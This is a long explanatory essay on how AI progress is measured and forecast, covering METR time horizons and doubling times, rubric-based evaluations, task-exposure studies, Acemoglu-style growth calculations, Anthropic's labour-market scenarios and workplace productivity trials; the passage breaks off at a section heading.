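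As a hypothetical example, if the models would have answered 80% of the questions correctly with enough room, and a random 22% of runs were cut off, counting the blanks as wrong answers would lower the score to about 62%. But the cut-offs are unlikely to be random. Hard questions usually take more working, so they would run out of budget more often, and the data would seem to show that the models' accuracy drops sharply on hard questions. Because that result is believable, anyone who reads only the write-up would find the mistake hard to spot.

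A researcher who wondered why so many answers were blank could easily open a few, see that they had all hit the limit, and rerun them with a higher limit. But she has to suspect her own setup before she interprets the result. If she doesn't, the full study that follows will investigate an effect that doesn't exist, even if the rest of the experiment is excellent, with working code and clear charts.

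*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides stronger evidence that open-ended research is difficult for agents. It describes another Epoch test, in which agents had to invent a way of improving how AI models learn. Epoch compared their best method with one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments and achieved at most 15% of the human method's gains. So far the test uses only one paper for comparison, and most human researchers would fail to match a published advance in most attempts.

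### Why 65% of a rubric is a rejected piece of work

Epoch's rubric describes the minimum for acceptable work, so only a score of 100% means a task is ready for automation. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. A reviewer also has to check everything, because they don't know in advance which 35% is wrong.

A rejected draft can still save time if it is quick to repair. Let *h* be the time a person needs to do the whole task, *r* the time to review the draft and *f* the fraction of the original work that the repairs require. The draft saves time only if

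*r* + *fh* < *h*.

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and reviewing a model's draft takes two. If every rubric item represents the same amount of work, repairing the missing 35% takes three and a half hours, for a total of five and a half. But Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier items first. If the missing items account for 80% of the work, repairs take eight hours and the draft saves no time. The research tasks fit this pattern, since models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

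Under the all-or-nothing standard, a steadily rising average score could produce almost no usable work for a long time and then a great deal within a few model releases. Suppose a rubric has twenty items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 82% per item, about 2% of its work would be fully acceptable. At 95% this rises to 36%, and at 99% to 82%. Real items are not independent or equally hard, so these numbers are only a guide. Hong and colleagues expect a similar pattern, with people handing over one task after another as AI reaches the required standard.

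Epoch removed basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing the task makes the published average understate how well models do on Epoch's work as a whole, and the same will happen each time Epoch drops a task that models have mastered. Fable 5.1 also produced the cluttered graphic, and someone at Epoch still has to decide what a chart should show.

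## Projecting measured progress forward

A benchmark score shows what a system could do on the day of the test. To predict a date from a series of scores, a forecaster needs a quantity that has grown at a steady rate and a level that would count as success, and must assume that the growth will continue. Percentage scores are awkward for this because their growth must slow as they approach 100%. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit: the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

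### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task against the clock. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
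2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon, and METR plots it against the model's release date.

If *t* is the length of a task, *p* the model's chance of completing it and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve is

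ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β(ln *h* − ln *t*).

The left side is the log-odds of success. It is zero when *p* is 50%, which happens when *t* equals *h*. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks the agent always completes could hand those over now, but would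 waste money retrying the ones it always fails.

### From a doubling time to a date

In the original data, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the new estimate of recent growth was faster. The ranges in the table are confidence intervals.

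| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the measurement. On the revised tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

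If the doubling time is *D*, the time needed to get from a horizon of *h* to a target of *H* is

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

Suppose the best model has an eight-hour horizon and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The target is about 21 times as long, or 4.4 doublings. Reaching it would take 31 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 18 months if each takes four, which is close to the pace since 2023.

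Few employers would accept a 50% chance of success. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so the formula puts the 80% horizon 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, so the gap was about 3.3 doublings and β was about 0.6. If the eight-hour model has the same β, its 80% horizon must double 7.7 times to reach one month. That would take 54 months at the slower pace and 31 at the faster one.

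Requiring 99% reliability would add another 7.7 doublings, or 31 months even at the faster pace. This estimate is only illustrative, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How uncertain the horizons are

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach a month in about June 2027 starting from 12 hours, August 2026 from 66 hours, or November 2027 from 5.3 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

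The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. When it checked its own method, METR (2026) found that removing the tasks it had published would cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Almost all of the drop came from losing the model's high scores on a handful of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

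The choice of curve also has odd effects. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved the model's record. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, so the long wait between 50% and 80% in the example above may be partly due to how the curve is fitted.

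Errors in the human times can make measured horizons too high or too low. METR estimates that noise in these times may have inflated Opus 4.6's horizon enough to justify reducing it by 25–40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

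A forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the horizon. A twofold error in the horizon moves the predicted date by one doubling, or about four months at the recent pace. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of four moved the date in the example by more than a year.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason to doubt that all doublings are equally hard. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a person, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily for longer ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth in the plot. But leading models moved through the easier range after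 2023, which may have made recent doubling times look shorter than they would on a set of tasks whose difficulty rose evenly.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with full instructions, and a program can score the result. METR counts a task as two hours long if a new hire or freelancer would need two hours to do it. An employee who already knew the project would often be faster. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

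METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. Where METR lacked results for individual tasks, it estimated horizons from overall success rates. On its own tasks, these estimates usually came within 25% of those from the full method. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A projected date for month-long programming tasks therefore can't be used for month-long architectural or legal tasks.

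The method fails on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates were flat or rose slightly with project length. A flat curve has a β of about zero, and Claude Fable 5's curve, at roughly 16%, never reaches 50%, so it has no horizon. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A client with a mixed set of projects can learn very little from human completion times about which ones to give to a machine.

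METR has since tried to include work that is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on tasks relevant to AI research. The set included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid progress on tasks that a program can check may not carry over to tasks like these two.

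### Workers' ratings of ordinary tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. The team, from MIT's FutureTech research group, started with O*NET's task lists and kept the tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task, for a total of 12,078 examples from 6,648 tasks, and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings.

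The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably see it. Scores of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing, which is augmentation. A 7 meant it was just good enough to use unedited, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal tasks had the lowest rate of usable answers, 49.8%, compared with 63.9% for office and administrative support.

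Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of a usable answer by 0.27, equivalent to a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from 60%. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data, the same increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08. They call METR's steep pattern a "crashing wave", because better models suddenly succeed at tasks of a length that earlier models failed at. They call their own flatter pattern a "rising tide", because success improves gradually on both short and long tasks.

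The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of all lengths, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The same progress looks much more dramatic when measured as a time horizon, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate, which doubled every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer the change in success rates, because when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, even a tiny improvement greatly lengthens the horizon. With a slope as steep as METR's, the same improvement in log-odds would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months, so doubling times from tests with different slopes aren't comparable.

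If progress continues at this pace, they project that models will produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. The range is 85–96% for average-worker quality and 78–91% for better-than-average quality. The calculation adds a constant amount, about 0.36 on their figures, to the log-odds of success each year. A task of typical length had a 57% success rate in mid-2024, or log-odds of 0.28. After six years, the log-odds would be 2.44, a success rate of about 92%. Yearly gains in percentage points shrink as the success rate nears 100%, and they don't expect nearly perfect results at average quality until about 2035.

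The projection applies to a narrower job than most employees have. Each request contained all the necessary information. The models could not open files or ask a colleague, and their answers were limited to 700 words. Supplying the information may have removed much of the work that makes some tasks take longer, which would help explain the flat curve. The raters also judged answers by reading them, so they could have accepted plausible but invented claims. Even if the projection is right, 3% to 12% of answers would still need work in 2030, and someone would have to check the answers to find them.

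### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines its benchmarks using item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques from educational testing that METR's method also draws on. The techniques estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Results from models that have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one put the two on the same scale, so the index can continue after the easy one is saturated.

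However, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index is harder to interpret. Its scale is not tied to anything outside the tests, so no score corresponds to a month of work, and doubling the score doesn't mean a model is twice as capable. The index is better suited to detecting a change in the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

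To get a date from the index, forecasters have to convert it into another measure, such as METR's horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares one such conversion with what AI companies report about their own work. The conversion gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google's (about nine minutes).

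The internal figures show a large gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, but they are weaker evidence that progress is slow. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Both gains are more than one unit of log-odds in seven months, while the workers' ratings improved by about a third of a unit a year. Rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some failures may not be the agents' fault, since researchers sometimes attempt things that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam also discusses.

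### What could bend the trends

Mertens and colleagues regard their projection as an upper bound, mainly because it assumes that computing power keeps growing as it has. Developers have already increased the computing power behind leading models by several orders of magnitude, and each further increase costs more. Increasing model size may also improve performance on long tasks less than the overall trend suggests. Workers rated models with over 100 billion parameters clearly higher than smaller ones on short tasks but only modestly higher on long ones, whereas they rated newer models higher than older ones on tasks of every length.

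Part of the recent acceleration may be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. A developer that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1% to 50% gives it fifty times as much compute without buying more chips. The developer can't repeat that increase, so compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as total training compute. If this explains the short doubling times since 2024, they should lengthen again.

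AI's help with AI research could push progress above the current trend, because better models do more research, which produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubled pace at Anthropic rules out strong versions of the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra research labour. He still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. Extra labour produces more ideas to test, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a large experiment needs.

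Past data can't show whether the growth rate will rise or fall. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also found no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

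A change in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Starting from the model with an eight-hour horizon, it would then take about 15 months to reach a horizon of one working month at 50% success. If each doubling took 10% more time instead, it would take about 21 months. At 80% success, the same two assumptions give 22 and 43 months.

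## Estimating how much work AI could do

Benchmarks cover the tasks that researchers choose to test. Exposure studies instead rate every task on a list, usually O*NET's, and add up the ratings to get a figure for a job or a whole economy. Other researchers combine these figures with estimates of cost and adoption to calculate how much more the economy might produce or how many people might have to change jobs.

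### Rating tasks and adding them up

The best-known early estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from O*NET ratings of traits such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of US employment. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two, but they did not predict how many would disappear.

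Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's method treated everyone with the same job title alike. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn later used survey data on what individual workers did, and found only 9% of US jobs at high risk of automation. Most people in supposedly automatable occupations also did things that a machine couldn't.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead of occupations and considered only language models. They counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. They used three grades:

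- no exposure;
- direct exposure, if a chatbot alone could save the time;
- exposure through software, if someone would first have to build a tool on top of the model.

The study scores each occupation by giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Suppose a receptionist has three core tasks (writing letters, booking appointments and greeting visitors) and two supplemental ones (translating leaflets and watering the plants), for a total weight of eight. If letters and leaflets are directly exposed, direct exposure is 3/8, or 37.5%. If booking is exposed through software, counting it in full raises the total to 62.5%. The study's main measure gives software exposure half weight, which makes the receptionist 50% exposed.

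On this measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Human raters judged 15% of all tasks directly exposed and 47% exposed when they included software. When GPT-4 rated the same tasks, the share including software was 56%. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. No workers at the lowest of O*NET's five levels of job preparation were in occupations more than half exposed, compared with 34.5% of workers at the fourth level.

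The raters knew language models well but often knew little about the jobs. They usually rated a general activity without seeing which occupation it belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who hands over cash and an online merchant who emails a receipt. People and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure 81% of the time, but random ratings would have agreed about 75% of the time, because each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed. When they included software, they agreed 82% of the time, against about 50% by chance. The figure that includes software is therefore more reliable, at least as a record of what informed people believed in 2023.

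### Language models and robots together

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) extends the method to machines that act in the physical world. It concludes that language models or robots could do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time. Physical tasks take up 46% of working time, and robots can do 74% of those, or 34% of all working time, according to a Korean news article, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). To bring the total to 80%, language models must be able to do at least another 46% of work, measured by working time, that robots can't do. If all of that is non-physical, language models can do about 85% of non-physical work.

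The tasks that robots "can do" include even those they manage only on an assembly line designed for them, as well as those they can do in a tidy warehouse or on an open road. When Anthropic took cost into account, robots were competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A robot can weld, for instance, but 최 reports that automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

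Cost is less of a barrier for language models. On GDPval, a professional's review cost far more than running the model.

### Why exposure does not predict job loss

Exposure covers work that AI speeds up as well as work it takes over. A lawyer counts as exposed if a chatbot lets her draft contracts twice as fast, and also if her firm no longer needs her to draft at all. Even when AI can do a task completely, the rest of the job may remain. Anthropic gives the example of teaching, where AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom.

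Employment also depends on demand. If each accountant can serve twice as many clients, and lower fees attract twice as many clients, firms need as many accountants as before.

Wages can move in the opposite direction to employment, according to a paper by the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson, which Krass summarises in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?* Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, which requires training, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. The inventory clerks kept the counting and weighing, which almost anyone can learn, so their numbers grew and their pay fell. Both occupations were highly exposed, so an exposure score would not have distinguished them.

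Estimates of how much work AI could do may not predict how much it will do. In a similar estimate from 2009, the economist Alan Blinder judged that roughly a quarter of US jobs could move abroad, but a decade later employment data showed no such loss, as IBTimes UK notes. Blinder may still have been right about which jobs could move, because companies can have reasons not to do what is technically possible. Existing measures of exposure to AI explain only about half of the variation in which workers use it, according to research by Alexander Bick and colleagues that the investment firm Apollo (2026) cites.

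### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned exposure into an estimate of economic growth in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. If the cost of one part of the economy's work falls, overall productivity rises by about that cost saving times the part's share of the economy. He therefore multiplied three numbers:

exposed share × share worth automating × cost saving.

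Acemoglu took the exposed share from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and, after weighting it by economic value, put it at 19.9%. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of this within ten years. Experiments with writers and customer service workers suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour made up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. The product is

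0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a rise in productivity of about 0.66% over the whole decade. The table shows what happens if one input changes and the others stay the same. The alternative values are illustrative.

| Change | Ten-year gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Exposed share of 50% instead of 19.9% | 1.7% |
| 80% of exposed work worth automating instead of 23% | 2.3% |
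| Labour cost saving of 55% instead of 27% | 1.3% |
| All three | about 12% |

No single change produces an economic transformation, but all three together make the gain almost eighteen times as large. Someone who thinks Acemoglu was moderately too cautious on all three points would therefore expect a far larger gain than he does.

His inputs now look low. The savings come from experiments with much weaker models. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a system trained for one task, while a language model can do thousands of tasks without separate training. The calculation also leaves out anything AI might do that people don't already do, such as new discoveries.

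*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research institute, uses a product of the same form. In its middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it 40% of the times they do those tasks, and it cuts the cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. With labour at 60% of income, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. The full model, which this product approximates, gives 2.9%.

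### Automation as a matter of degree

In his second input, Acemoglu treats a task as either worth automating or not. Thompson, Martin Fleming and others at MIT argue that companies can usually choose to automate part of it instead. By Krass's account of their paper, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, full automation suits tasks with few subtasks, while partial automation suits more complicated ones. The last part of a task is often the most expensive to automate because it contains the rare and awkward cases.

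Suppose an insurer spends $500,000 a year on sorting claims. A system that handles 70% of them costs $100,000 a year and saves $350,000 in labour, for a net gain of $250,000. A system that handles 95% costs $300,000 and saves $475,000, for a net gain of $175,000. The insurer should choose the weaker system, even though the stronger one is available and would also save money.

An insurer ten times as large that could use the same systems at the same price would instead gain more from the 95% system ($4.45 million) than from the 70% system ($3.4 million). Software companies can create this scale by selling one system to many small insurers, so a task may become worth automating without any advance in AI.

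The MIT researchers applied their approach to computer vision and found that the tasks attractive to automate accounted for less than 4% of US labour compensation. This is good evidence that exposure can greatly exceed profitable use. The evidence is weaker for office work, because the developers of language models already spread their costs over hundreds of millions of users. In an office, checking is more likely than development to make the last part expensive.

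### The limit set by the remaining tasks

Even free and perfect automation of some tasks has a limited effect if people must still do the others. Let *a* be the share of working time that AI speeds up and *s* the number of times faster that work becomes. A job that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *a* hours for the unchanged part and *a*/*s* for the rest, so output per worker rises by a factor of

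1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 65% of the work ten times faster, work that took one hour now takes 0.35 + 0.065 = 0.415 hours, and output per worker rises about 2.4 times.

| Share of time sped up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
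| 65% | 1.5× | 2.4× | 2.9× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |

Once AI does its part of a job ten times faster, further speedups save little time. Extending AI from 65% to 80% of the work saves more time than making the first 65% instant. If AI sped up 65% of the work tenfold, the worker would spend 84% of her time on the tasks it can't speed up, so the job would feel quite different.

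The remaining work can grow, too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that AI agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in August 2026. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. A worker with the 2.4-fold gain who had to do this would have half the week left for her job and would produce only 1.2 times as much as before. Anthropic's employees instead build tools to monitor the agents, which saves reading time but leaves some of the output unread.

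The formula assumes that tasks always go together in fixed proportions, like one client meeting for each contract. In practice, clients might want more drafts per meeting once drafts are cheap. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model where workers can move freely between tasks, output per worker rises by a factor of

((1 − *a*) + *a* × *s*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1)).

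When σ is zero, this is the earlier formula. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5, which would raise the 2.4-fold gain to 3.2. The ceiling, which assumes the AI's work is instant, would rise from 2.9 to about 8.2, and at a σ of 1 there would be no ceiling. As long as σ is below 1, the slow human tasks take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper, which is why economists call them weak links. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above it, so it is uncertain how much the remaining tasks would hold back the economy.

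Weak links matter more when a mistake in one step can spoil the whole product. In Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product's quality depends on the quality of all its steps multiplied together. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time, the product is sound about 90% of the time. If one step goes right only 60% of the time and the other nine stay at 99%, this falls to 55%. Automating the other nine steps better then makes a person who can do the tenth well more valuable.

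### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues put most of these elements into one model of the US economy up to the start of 2030. It divides workers into two groups, and AI affects only the tasks of those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62% of employment. These occupations include management, professional, sales and office work, so they cover nurses and shop assistants as well as knowledge workers. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios.

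| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
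| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario is the one in which more than one in five white-collar jobs disappear. A simplified version of the calculation, which lets workers change occupations freely, shows where the loss comes from:

1. AI does 30% of the economy's tasks (50% × 60%) and automates nine-tenths of those, or 27% of all tasks. Since they are all cognitive tasks, this is about 43% of cognitive work.
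2. Faster work on the tasks that AI augments frees a little more labour. The tasks left to people would need only about 72% of the workforce at their old levels.
3. The economy is richer and wants more of the work that people still do. In the model, the whole workforce spreads over it, with about 1.39 times as many people on each unaffected task (1/0.72).
4. People keep 57% of cognitive work, and this growth brings cognitive employment back up to about 77% of its original level, a loss of 23%.

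The full simulation gives 21.5%, partly because it counts only the losses after mid-2026. Unemployment rises because changing occupations is hard. The extreme scenario assumes that a displaced cognitive worker's search for a job outside the group is only 4% as effective as a search within it, compared with 17% in normal times.

The simplified calculation also shows which assumptions matter most. If people gained one new task for every two that AI automated, roughly the American rate from 1987 to 2017, the loss would fall from 23% to 10%. If half of AI use were augmentation, it would be 15%. If AI did 10% of the economy's tasks instead of 30%, it would be 6%. Mass displacement would therefore require rapid adoption, nearly complete automation and no new work for people, all within a few years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the scenario would probably require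 AI that improves itself.

Some economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model leaves out government policy and the possibility that unemployed people would spend less and so cause further job losses, which could make the extreme case worse.

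Adoption is the easiest assumption to check over time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, a figure they consider conservative. They estimate that people used it for about a tenth of those tasks, so AI had a part in only 1.4% of all tasks. That share would have to double about every nine and a half months to reach 30% by the start of 2030. In the substantial scenario it doubles about every 14 months, and in the modest one about every 28.

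## Experiments with people at work

Estimates of AI's economic effects, such as Acemoglu's, depend on how much time AI saves, which is best measured by experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who gets an AI tool, or which tasks people may use it for. The groups should then be alike on average, so a difference in their work that is too large to be luck probably comes from the tool. When a company introduces a tool in stages, economists can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting, but this is weaker evidence if managers chose who went first.

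### The trials of 2023

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who had it took about 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer support workers while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour, and most of the gain went to the less experienced.

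Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more product development tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers than those without it. The researchers also chose a business case in which they expected GPT-4 to mislead people. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the case, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

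### Programmers who felt faster

Early programming trials also found gains. In one, an AI assistant cut the time needed by 56%, but the task was to write a very basic web server. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI made programmers at a large company about 21% faster on a set task.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that used real work instead. Sixteen programmers listed bugs to fix and features to add in open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, the researchers then allowed or forbade AI at random, with equal odds. When allowed AI, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude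 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took about 119 with it. A programmer who believed AI had saved 20% of the time must have thought the task would otherwise have taken nearly 150 minutes. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that it was therefore faster.

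Using AI was optional in this trial. A programmer who knew exactly when it would help could have avoided the slowdown by using it only then, so misjudgement was probably part of the cause. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as one of five likely factors, along with the programmers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size, unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, and unreliable output. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

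The slowdown is weak evidence about programming in general, because the sixteen participants were working on code they knew intimately and had the least to gain from help. Becker and colleagues think AI may well speed up work on new or unfamiliar projects. The gap between felt and measured speed is a broader reason for caution, because company surveys rely on the same kind of self-assessment. When METR surveyed technology workers in 2026, seven said that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. According to Clawdbytes (2026), METR could examine public output for two of them, and both appeared to have substantially overstated their gains.

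### Volunteers who would not work without AI

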